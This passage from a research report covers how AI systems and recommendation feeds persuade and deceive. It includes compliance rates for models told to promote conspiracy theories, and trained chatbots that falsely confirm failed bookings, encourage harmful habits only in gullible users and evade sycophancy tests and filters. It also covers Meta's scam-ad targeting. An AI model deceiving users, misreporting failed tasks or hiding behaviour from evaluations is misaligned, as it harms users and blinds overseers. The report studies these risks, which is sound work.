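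In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI that promoted the theory more highly than the one that argued against it. They said it gave more new information, made stronger arguments and was more collaborative. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so the promoting AI was agreeing with them.

The fourth experiment used newer models. The table shows the results for each model when told to argue for a theory. A claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 in an automatic fact-check. The last column gives the share of conversations in which the model tried to follow its instructions.

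| Model | Change in belief (points) | False claims | Followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | 88% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and sometimes refused outright. The other three new models mostly complied, so a developer's safeguards can prevent this use but often don't.

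In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues stopped allowing the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief by roughly two-thirds less than in the earlier experiments, but still lowered belief by about the same amount, 11.0 points. They did not preregister this experiment, and they compared its participants with separately recruited samples, but the difference is large.

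Part of the fall came from the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model failed to support the theory, often because it drifted into arguing against the theory while setting out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. By that estimate, weaker arguments caused a little over half of the total reduction, and the conversations that failed to support the theory caused the rest.

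The result seems to conflict with the UK experiments, where falsehood gave no advantage. The difference could be that few true claims support a theory like chemtrails. A model allowed to invent evidence can keep producing it, while a model limited to true claims soon runs short. Inventing evidence may therefore help even if each false claim persuades no better than a true one would. The functional account of deception applies more clearly here than in the policy debates.

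The new models' results are consistent with this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, yet raised belief the most. The three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An instruction to be accurate also can't stop a model from misleading people with true statements, which is the paltering that Liang and colleagues found in their virtual shop. A model can select suggestive facts, omit their context and combine them to imply something false. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of the three GPT-4o experiments. When the model argued for a theory in these conversations, belief in it still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

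Any deception in most of these conversations was intentional, because the researchers asked for a one-sided case and permitted lies. But an operator who believed a conspiracy theory could mislead people unintentionally by giving a chatbot the same instructions as in the third experiment, including the demand for accuracy.

### Selling books through a chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the same ability in a shopping task. They asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or the reader's tastes. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked with one of five models,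 including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
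| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share who picked one, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The labels and warning lowered it by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

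The models rarely made provably false claims. Salvi and colleagues checked the models' book descriptions against the catalogue and compared sponsored books with the others. Praise that the catalogue showed to be false, such as an invented award, was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Plausible praise that the catalogue could not confirm, such as a claim about a book's cultural importance, was 43 points more common.

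The models also played down the unsponsored books. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common in descriptions of these books than in descriptions of sponsored ones, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. These two tactics were more strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book than any other tactic, including telling readers that a book suited their tastes. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these associations may not be causal. If they are, tuning a shop's chatbot to increase sales would teach it to play down the alternatives, and a filter for false statements would not prevent this.

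The persuaded readers showed no clear sign of valuing their books less. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the chosen book, 30% to 39% of participants in each condition kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and about 1 point on the search page. The choice involved little money and took place in a single session, so the result may not apply to expensive or risky purchases, such as financial products.

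### Advertising inside chatbot answers

Chatbots are expensive to train and run, which gives companies a reason to sell advertising in them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort". By spring 2026, according to Salvi and colleagues, OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Google had been showing them in its AI-written search summaries since 2024. OpenAI had also let users buy products within ChatGPT, while Amazon and Walmart had their own shopping assistants, Rufus and Sparky. Between 30% and 45% of US consumers used generative AI to research and compare products.

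An advertisement separate from the chatbot's answer is most like the condition in which sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. That condition had little effect. Large effects appeared only when the model giving the advice also had instructions to sell. The experiment is not evidence that any company has given its chatbot such instructions.

A company could get a similar result without writing them, by training a chatbot partly on purchases or advertising revenue. Outsiders would find this hard to detect without access to the system's objectives and logs.

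## How personalisation finds and reaches the people who can be misled

Personalisation takes two forms. Targeting means choosing which people receive a message or a behaviour, and tailoring means changing a message to suit the person who receives it. A fraudster is targeting when he shows one fake investment offer only to people who have clicked on similar offers, and tailoring when he writes a different offer for each person based on their age and job. Targeting matters more for deception because a falsehood that would lose money if everybody saw it can be profitable when only selected people do.

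### When deception pays

Suppose that a share v of a system's users are susceptible, meaning that they reward a deceptive message more than an honest one. Let g be the reward the system gains from deceiving each of them. The other users see through the deception or dislike it, and they complain, leave or give a bad rating, so the system loses l on each of them. Both g and l are relative to what an honest message would have earned. Deceiving everyone changes the average reward per user by

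v g − (1 − v) l

and so pays only if v g is greater than (1 − v) l. If 2% of users are susceptible and g and l are both 1, the system loses 0.96 per user. Tuning it to this reward would favour honesty.

Now suppose the system can see a sign of susceptibility, such as a past click or a remark in the conversation. A share t of susceptible users show the sign (the hit rate), and so does a share q of the others (the false-alarm rate). Deceiving only the people who show it changes the average reward by

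v t g − (1 − v) q l

With t = 90% and q = 1%, this is 0.018 − 0.0098, so deception now produces a net gain of about 0.008 per user, even though the users and their reactions are the same as before.

The condition for a gain can also be written as

t / q > (1 − v) l / (v g)

The left side is how many times more common the sign is among susceptible users than among others. In the example this ratio is 90, and deception is the better strategy whenever it exceeds 49. If the false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio would be 45 and deception would be the worse strategy. If only one user in a thousand were susceptible, the ratio would have to exceed 999 for deception to be the better strategy. A small susceptible minority is therefore safe only while the signs that identify it are imprecise.

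Targeting also makes deception harder to find. Among a million users, the system in the example deceives 18,000 susceptible people and 9,800 others, so about 97% of users get honest messages. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations should find about three deceptive ones, and has a 6% chance of finding none. If she writes her own test messages and none of them contains the sign, she will see only honest replies.

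A system can end up targeting people without anyone doing this calculation. Training that reinforces whatever earned the most reward in each kind of situation will move towards the same policy, provided the sign is in the model's input.

### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues, whose booking chatbot learned to hide errors, tested whether a model would learn such a policy in training without being steered towards it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users in four settings.

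| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
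| Advice | Is unsure about trying something risky, such as gambling | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks about a disputed issue and reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the chatbot held conversations that started from a stock of about 128,000 opening situations, and the simulated users rated its replies. Williams and colleagues labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to favour replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and avoid replies like those in the thumbs-down ones, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from labels on single answers instead of comparisons between two. The updated chatbot produced the conversations for the next round. They stopped when the ratings levelled off and examined the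 version with the highest ratings, the one a developer would probably have released.

This method relies on chance variation in the chatbot's replies rather than searching for new strategies. Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

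The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is the least realistic of the four. They set up the simulation so that users who took the risk reported a good experience, which raised those users' later ratings of the chatbot. The booking setting needs no such assumption, because no user could see the error.

### The 2% experiment

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. This is implausible for therapy, because many people would rather hear a hard truth than be encouraged in a habit they know is harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a majority who rewarded sound advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement of the habit.

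Each user had a short profile, much like the notes a chatbot's memory feature keeps, giving the person's age, job, history, character and habits of thought. A minority of the profiles implied that the person was gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the rest implied independence. One profile in the minority described a 49-year-old IT manager who was struggling to quit smoking and tended to follow suggestions without questioning them.

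Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. When Williams and colleagues gave it two user profiles that differed only in character traits, it encouraged the harmful habit in one case and not the other. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gullible users shrank. It also remained when the profiles did not call anyone gullible, because the chatbot used other differences between the groups to identify gullible users.

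The inequality explains why such a small minority was enough. The instructions for writing the profiles differed between the two groups, so the profiles probably gave the chatbot a hit rate close to 100% and very few false alarms. With no false alarms, deception is rewarded on balance however small the minority is. A real chatbot has to infer susceptibility from much noisier clues and might not achieve a ratio of 49. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots will learn in training to use a sign of susceptibility if there is one, but it doesn't show how reliable such signs are among real users.

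The experiment identifies a risk specific to feedback from users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users describe themselves as they talk, so the model can learn to adapt its behaviour to what they reveal.

### Tests and safeguards that missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two published measures of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour. The therapy model trained with only 2% of such users scored the same as the original model.

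The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue. Backdoors are normally planted by an attacker, but this one came from ordinary training on user approval. General tests are unlikely to contain the cue. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update to the whole public and withdrew it within days, but a version that flattered only one user in fifty could have stayed in use much longer.

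Two safeguards gave mixed results. One mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the models' scores on the published tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other safeguard was to have GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot learned from them. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and another that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking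 instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

That question contains no false statement, but it keeps the user from discovering the error. A traveller who decides to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that passed. In the booking and advice conversations, the filter missed many of the subtler cases. Only the developer can run this kind of check well, because it requires conversations like those used in training, which outside testers rarely have.

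### The reasons the model gave

Williams and colleagues also had a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. They had trained the model with users, 10% of whom rewarded encouragement. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the profile. Quite often it wrote that it was willing to manipulate or deceive people for their own benefit, and in rare cases it stated openly harmful aims. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do.

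If the notes faithfully recorded why the model acted, some of these replies would come close to deception in the traditional sense, which requires an intention. But other research has found that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. The functional account of deception doesn't depend on the notes. It counts the false booking confirmations as deceptive because users who believed them gave good ratings, and training reinforced the confirmations for that reason.

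### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's advertising business is the best-documented case of a deployed system that steers deceptive content towards people who respond to it. On 6 November 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on internal Meta documents (full text in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

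According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them. Meta's personalisation system is designed to match advertisements to a user's interests, and it treats a click on a fake investment offer as a sign of interest, as it would a click on any other advertisement. Past clicks therefore identify susceptible people without anyone at Meta having to look for them. Horwitz reported no figures on how many more scam advertisements these users see, so the size of the effect is unknown.

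Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer takes $100 from each victim and pays each time someone sees his advertisement. If he shows it to everyone and 2% fall for it, each viewing earns him $2 on average, so he can't afford to pay more. If he reaches only people who show the sign in the earlier example, about 65% of viewers are susceptible and he can pay up to $65. Clicks are surely a much weaker sign than that, but any useful sign lets a scammer bid more for the same advertising space than he could without it.

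Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Below that threshold, one of its main remedies is to charge suspected scammers more in the auctions that decide which advertisements people see. These "penalty bids" should price out scammers who reach few susceptible people before those who reach many. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that tests in the months after Meta introduced them showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

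The 95% threshold reflects a judgement about how much harm each kind of mistake does. It would be the best choice if wrongly banning an honest advertiser did 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one in place, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A person who loses her savings to an advertiser judged 90% likely to be fraudulent, and therefore not banned, might weigh the two mistakes differently.

Other rules favoured keeping advertisers on the platform. A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found only 23% broke the company's rules. A February 2025 document barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue,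 or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, but a November 2024 document put its revenue from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. That revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025. The documents record plans to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

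A second investigation by Horwitz and Engen Tham, in December 2025, suggested that the volume of such advertising depends heavily on enforcement. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

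Most of this evidence concerns how advertisements reach people, not who or what wrote them. Horwitz found one link to generated text. To test Meta's controls, he placed advertisements promising a 10% weekly return, and Meta's systems offered to improve them with AI. More than 20,000 users saw the advertisements.

Fraudsters intend to deceive, the software that delivers their scams has no intent, and Meta falls somewhere between the two. Its staff knew that its platforms carried a great deal of fraud and that users who clicked on it were shown more, and they weighed stronger action against lost revenue.

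### The lawsuits against Meta

The Reuters reports led to several lawsuits. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025) quotes a complaint alleging that Meta knowingly exposes users to fraud to maximise engagement and revenue. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children* calls the case the first by an attorney general over fraud on Meta's platforms. In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America also sued Meta, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*.

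Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May, alleging in part that the company aimed scam advertisements at users who had clicked on similar ones before, according to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026). Rhode Island sued in October, and Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia* quotes the state's description of an advertising system that targets people by "their behavior, interests, and vulnerabilities". Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads* reports that Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year.

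Three people who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams have also sued Meta. They allege that its generative AI tools can produce hundreds of variants of an advertisement, optimised to reach vulnerable users, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*. If that is true, the tools would combine tailoring with targeting, so that each variant reaches the people who respond to it. The claim is untested. A federal judge dismissed an earlier class action over AI-assisted investment scams because securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims, as Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports.

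### How much tailoring adds

The largest test of tailoring with human subjects, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found a small effect. They tried three methods in experiments on British political issues. The first gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written reasons for it. The second fine-tuned the chatbot on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. The third used a reward model with the same data to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

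Tailoring added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no tailoring method added more than 1 point in any study. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which required no personal data, added about five times the average gain from tailoring.

Of the methods in these experiments, the third comes closest to the training loop of Williams and colleagues, because it chose replies by their predicted effect on a particular person. But it rewarded changes in political opinion, and no group of participants reacted in the opposite way to everyone else. Tailoring helps most when people want opposite things, and a good argument about housing policy may work for nearly everyone.

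A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. If tailoring worked on only 2% of the participants, a mean of 0.43 points would mean an average of 21.5 points among them. There is no sign that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises other research, some of which found larger effects from personalisation. In four studies, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles worked better than non-personalised ones. In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), separate from the later bookshop study, GPT-4 was given demographic information about its opponents and out-persuaded a human debater about two-thirds of the time. Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains from personalisation over a well-written general message.

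The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. The debate figure comes from comparing an AI that had personal data with a person, so it combines the advantage of being an AI with that of having the data. Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots that had the data with chatbots that didn't, which isolates the data's contribution. Tailoring also looks better when the general message it is compared with is weak, and their general instructions were already highly persuasive.

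Personal data given in advance should add less in a conversation than in a one-off advertisement. The author of a single written message can adapt it only to what they know beforehand, while a chatbot without a profile can respond to whatever the other person writes. The comparison group in the nine-minute conversations was therefore already receiving some tailoring.

The kind of data and the topic may also explain some of the difference. Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles, while Hackenburg and colleagues used mainly opinions, demographics and political affiliation. A trait such as openness to new experience could be better at predicting which advertisement someone will like than whether an argument will change their view of a policy. The studies differ in too many of these respects to show which matters most.

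Meguellati and colleagues compared AI with human writers in two tests. In the first, with 400 participants, the AI and human experts wrote advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Participants preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. In the second, with 800 participants, the advertisements used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. The AI did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and to what other people think or do (62.5%).

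These results don't show that tailoring is weaker than general persuasion. Both sides tailored their advertisements in the first test, so the tie doesn't show how either would have done against an untailored one. The second test also used pictures, and participants may have preferred the AI's images. It does show that an advertiser can get a persuasive text without personal data by appealing to authority or popularity. Such appeals are also easy to falsify, since a model can invent an expert's endorsement as easily as the material of a watch case.

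### Tailored falsehoods and chatbot memory

Tailoring can spread falsehoods even when its average effect on persuasion is small. Suppose an advertisement has a click rate of 5%, and adding an invented claim raises the rate to 9% among a tenth of the audience but lowers it to 4% among the rest. The average falls to 4.5%, so an advertiser running an ordinary A/B test would drop the claim. A system that kept the best version for each group would show the claim to the tenth who respond well to it and the true version to everyone else. Because the people put off by the claim would never see it, the overall click rate would rise to 5.4%.

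Finding such groups takes data, which limits how finely a system can divide its audience. In the earlier A/B test with 1,000 people per version, the false message won about 84% of the time. With 100 people per version, it would win only about 62% of the time, because chance would have more effect on the result. No seller can run a separate test on every customer, but systems that pool what they learn from similar people can do better with small groups.

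A chatbot's memory is another source of information about each user. Williams and colleagues point out that when a model has memory, users who give it feedback could unintentionally teach it a harmful behaviour that appears only with their profile. They expect the problem to be worse if a company trains a separate add-on to the model for each user.

A chatbot could also use its memory of a user to personalise advertisements in a conversation that feels private. Meguellati and colleagues cite research by Tang and colleagues in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot disclosed them, people trusted it less and found it more intrusive. A company that tunes its chatbot for user approval would therefore get better ratings by omitting the disclosure, unless a rule or another part of the reward prevents it.

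## Feeds ranked by engagement and the producers who adapt to them

A social media feed personalises only through targeting. It selects which posts each user sees, and in what order, without changing their wording. Large platforms usually base that order on how they expect the user to react. A false post can therefore rank above an accurate one if it is likely to start more arguments, and producers can learn to write posts that rank highly.

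### How reactions become a ranking

X, formerly Twitter, is a well-documented case because it publishes much of the code behind its For You feed. A release in August 2026 included the weights the system gives to different reactions, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces how that code builds a feed. The system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions about this particular user, such as the probability that she will like the post, reply to it or report it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

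score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Here P₁ is the predicted probability of the first reaction, w₁ is its weight, and so on. After some adjustments, the posts with the highest scores go to the top. None of the reactions JOPR lists is a judgement of whether the post is true, although separate rules can hide posts such as spam.

The weights change often. The table's 2023 figures come from *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Social Media Today and JOPR reported the weights for August 2026. The latest figures, from about the start of December, come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of a chatbot.

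| Reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 27 | 5 | – |
| Reply to a mutual follower's original post | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43 | −55.72 |
| Report | – | −234 | −234 |

A dash means that the source gives no figure. In 2023 a predicted reply counted 54 times as much as a predicted like. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist whom CSMaP quotes, thought this emphasis on replies was very similar to Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions".

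The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of past reactions. After the August release, some people divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, which JOPR points out is wrong. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

### A false post that outranks an accurate one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X's model predicts a 12% chance that a user will like an accurate post about her local hospital and a 1% chance that she will reply. For a false post claiming that the hospital is about to close, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, because people argue about the claim. With the August weights, and ignoring all other reactions, the scores are

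accurate post: 0.5 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.11

false post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.12

The false post ranks first. If the weight of a like rises to 0.708, as it had by December, and the reply weight stays at 5, the accurate post ranks first instead, with 0.135 to the false post's 0.128. The order changes when a like is worth 0.625. With the 2023 weights, the false post would have scored 0.56 and the accurate one 0.33.

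Negative reactions can also reverse the order. At the August weights, the false post loses its lead if the user's predicted chance of tapping "not interested" is just 1 in 4,000 higher for it than for the accurate post. But the model makes this prediction separately for each user, so someone who often reports false posts will see fewer of them than someone who tends to believe them. The formula can therefore keep a falsehood from the people most likely to object, as in the earlier example of an advertisement whose invented claim appears only to those who respond well to it.

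After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If a stranger wrote the false post and someone the user follows wrote the accurate one, the false post's score falls to 0.09 and the accurate post ranks first.

Outsiders can't verify that the live site runs the published code, and Mick found at least one switch missing from that code. X has also announced models that better predict how long people will spend on a post and whether they will read to the end. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in Tom's Guide, points out that an outrageous claim may hold attention as well as a useful explanation does.

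### False news before and after ranking

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) provide the best-known evidence that falsehood spreads well. They followed about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and sorted them into true and false using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations. False stories spread further and faster than true ones in every category, and the difference was largest for political news. The top 1% of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000.

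People, rather than bots, accounted for false stories spreading faster than true ones on Twitter. Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots sped up both equally. The gap remained when the researchers used software to remove posts that probably came from bots, according to PBS's *False news travels 6 times faster on Twitter than truthful news*. False stories were also more novel, and replies to them expressed more fear, disgust and surprise.

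The result doesn't measure the effect of ranking. Twitter showed posts mostly in reverse chronological order until 2016, so for most of the period the false stories spread through people's own decisions to share. But a model trained to predict shares from this kind of behaviour would give many false posts a higher score. The sample also contains only stories that fact-checkers chose to examine, which are probably more contentious than ordinary news.

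A few false stories also reached far more people than the rest. This looks like the heavy tail that makes Goodhart's law most harmful, although the data don't measure how valuable the stories were to readers.

### Comparisons with other feeds

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers compare a ranked feed with what the same person would have seen without it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a reverse chronological one in a preregistered audit. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side.

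Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted the posts the ranking selected, and users did not prefer the political ones. This weakens the defence that a feed only gives people what they want, at least for politics. In an exploratory analysis, ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with them.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that replies account for part of the mismatch. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, who completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed a browser extension that recorded both their feed of posts from accounts they followed and their ranked For You feed.

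Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that agreed with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Likes and reposts mostly went to posts people agreed with, but replies often went to posts they objected to. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what people saw next.

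The effect was stronger for Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that this could be because X carried more right-wing content or because Democrats were more willing to reply to posts they disliked. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations or prove that replies caused the mismatch.

However, X's own description of its feed supports the explanation. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. He said X had given this prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for that fall in the comment 404 Media quotes. The boost in the code is also smaller than he described. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

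In the hospital example, if a mutual follower had written the accurate post, this boost would raise its August score to 0.26, well above the 0.09 of a stranger's false post. But if mutual followers had written both posts, the false one would score higher, at 0.42. The boost protects users from strangers' ragebait, but it also increases the reward for arguments among mutual followers.

Another experiment found no clear relationship between ranking posts by engagement and ranking them by users' values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people use sliders to set how strongly their feed should favour each of the 19 values. They compared the resulting order with the engagement ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The average τ was 0.06, and individual results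 ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

An average near zero means engagement ranking was mostly unrelated to these values, not opposed to them. For some people, ranking by engagement and ranking by these values produced fairly similar orders. Epstein and colleagues' negative result comes from a different comparison, between posts that the For You feed amplified and those it didn't.

These audits measured hostility, preferences and values but did not count false statements, and a hostile post can be accurate. The evidence that ranking favours divisive content is therefore stronger than the evidence that it favours falsehood. Whether it also favours falsehood depends on whether false posts provoke more of the reactions that the weights reward, and Vosoughi and colleagues' results suggest they often do.

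### Engagement without a taste for falsehood

People who engage with false news may not like it. The engagement in Epstein and colleagues' study included replies, and people often reply to posts they dislike. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished clearly between content that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed would prioritise.

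*The Game Theory of Fake News* (Stewart and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason, which lies with producers. It models news outlets that try to generate engagement with either true or false stories, and readers with limited attention who try to find one kind or the other. An outlet can vary how many false stories it publishes over time, depending on how its readers have responded.

In the model, an outlet trying to spread misinformation does best by mixing true stories with false ones and publishing more false ones as engagement rises. Moderately inattentive readers can then engage more with false stories than with true ones, even if they prefer accurate news.

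An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose an outlet's readers go through wary and trusting periods. In wary periods, 4% of them engage with a true story and 3% with a false one. In trusting periods, the figures are 12% and 10%. Readers engage more with true stories in both periods. The outlet publishes nine true stories and one false one while readers are wary, then two true stories and eight false ones while they are trusting.

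Average engagement with its true stories is (9 × 4% + 2 × 12%) / 11, or 5.5%. For its false stories, it is (1 × 3% + 8 × 10%) / 9, or 9.2%. The false stories have the higher average because the outlet saved most of them for a time when readers engaged more with both kinds of story. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that readers preferred falsehood.

Stewart and colleagues also tested people's preferences for accuracy in the news. They conclude from both the model and the data that what readers engage with does not straightforwardly reveal what they want.

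The argument is about readers' tastes, and it doesn't make engagement ranking any safer. A feed that ranks by clicks counts the clicks on the outlet's false stories, whatever caused them. If one of those stories has a 10% chance of a click and another outlet's accurate story has a 5% chance, the feed will put the false one first.

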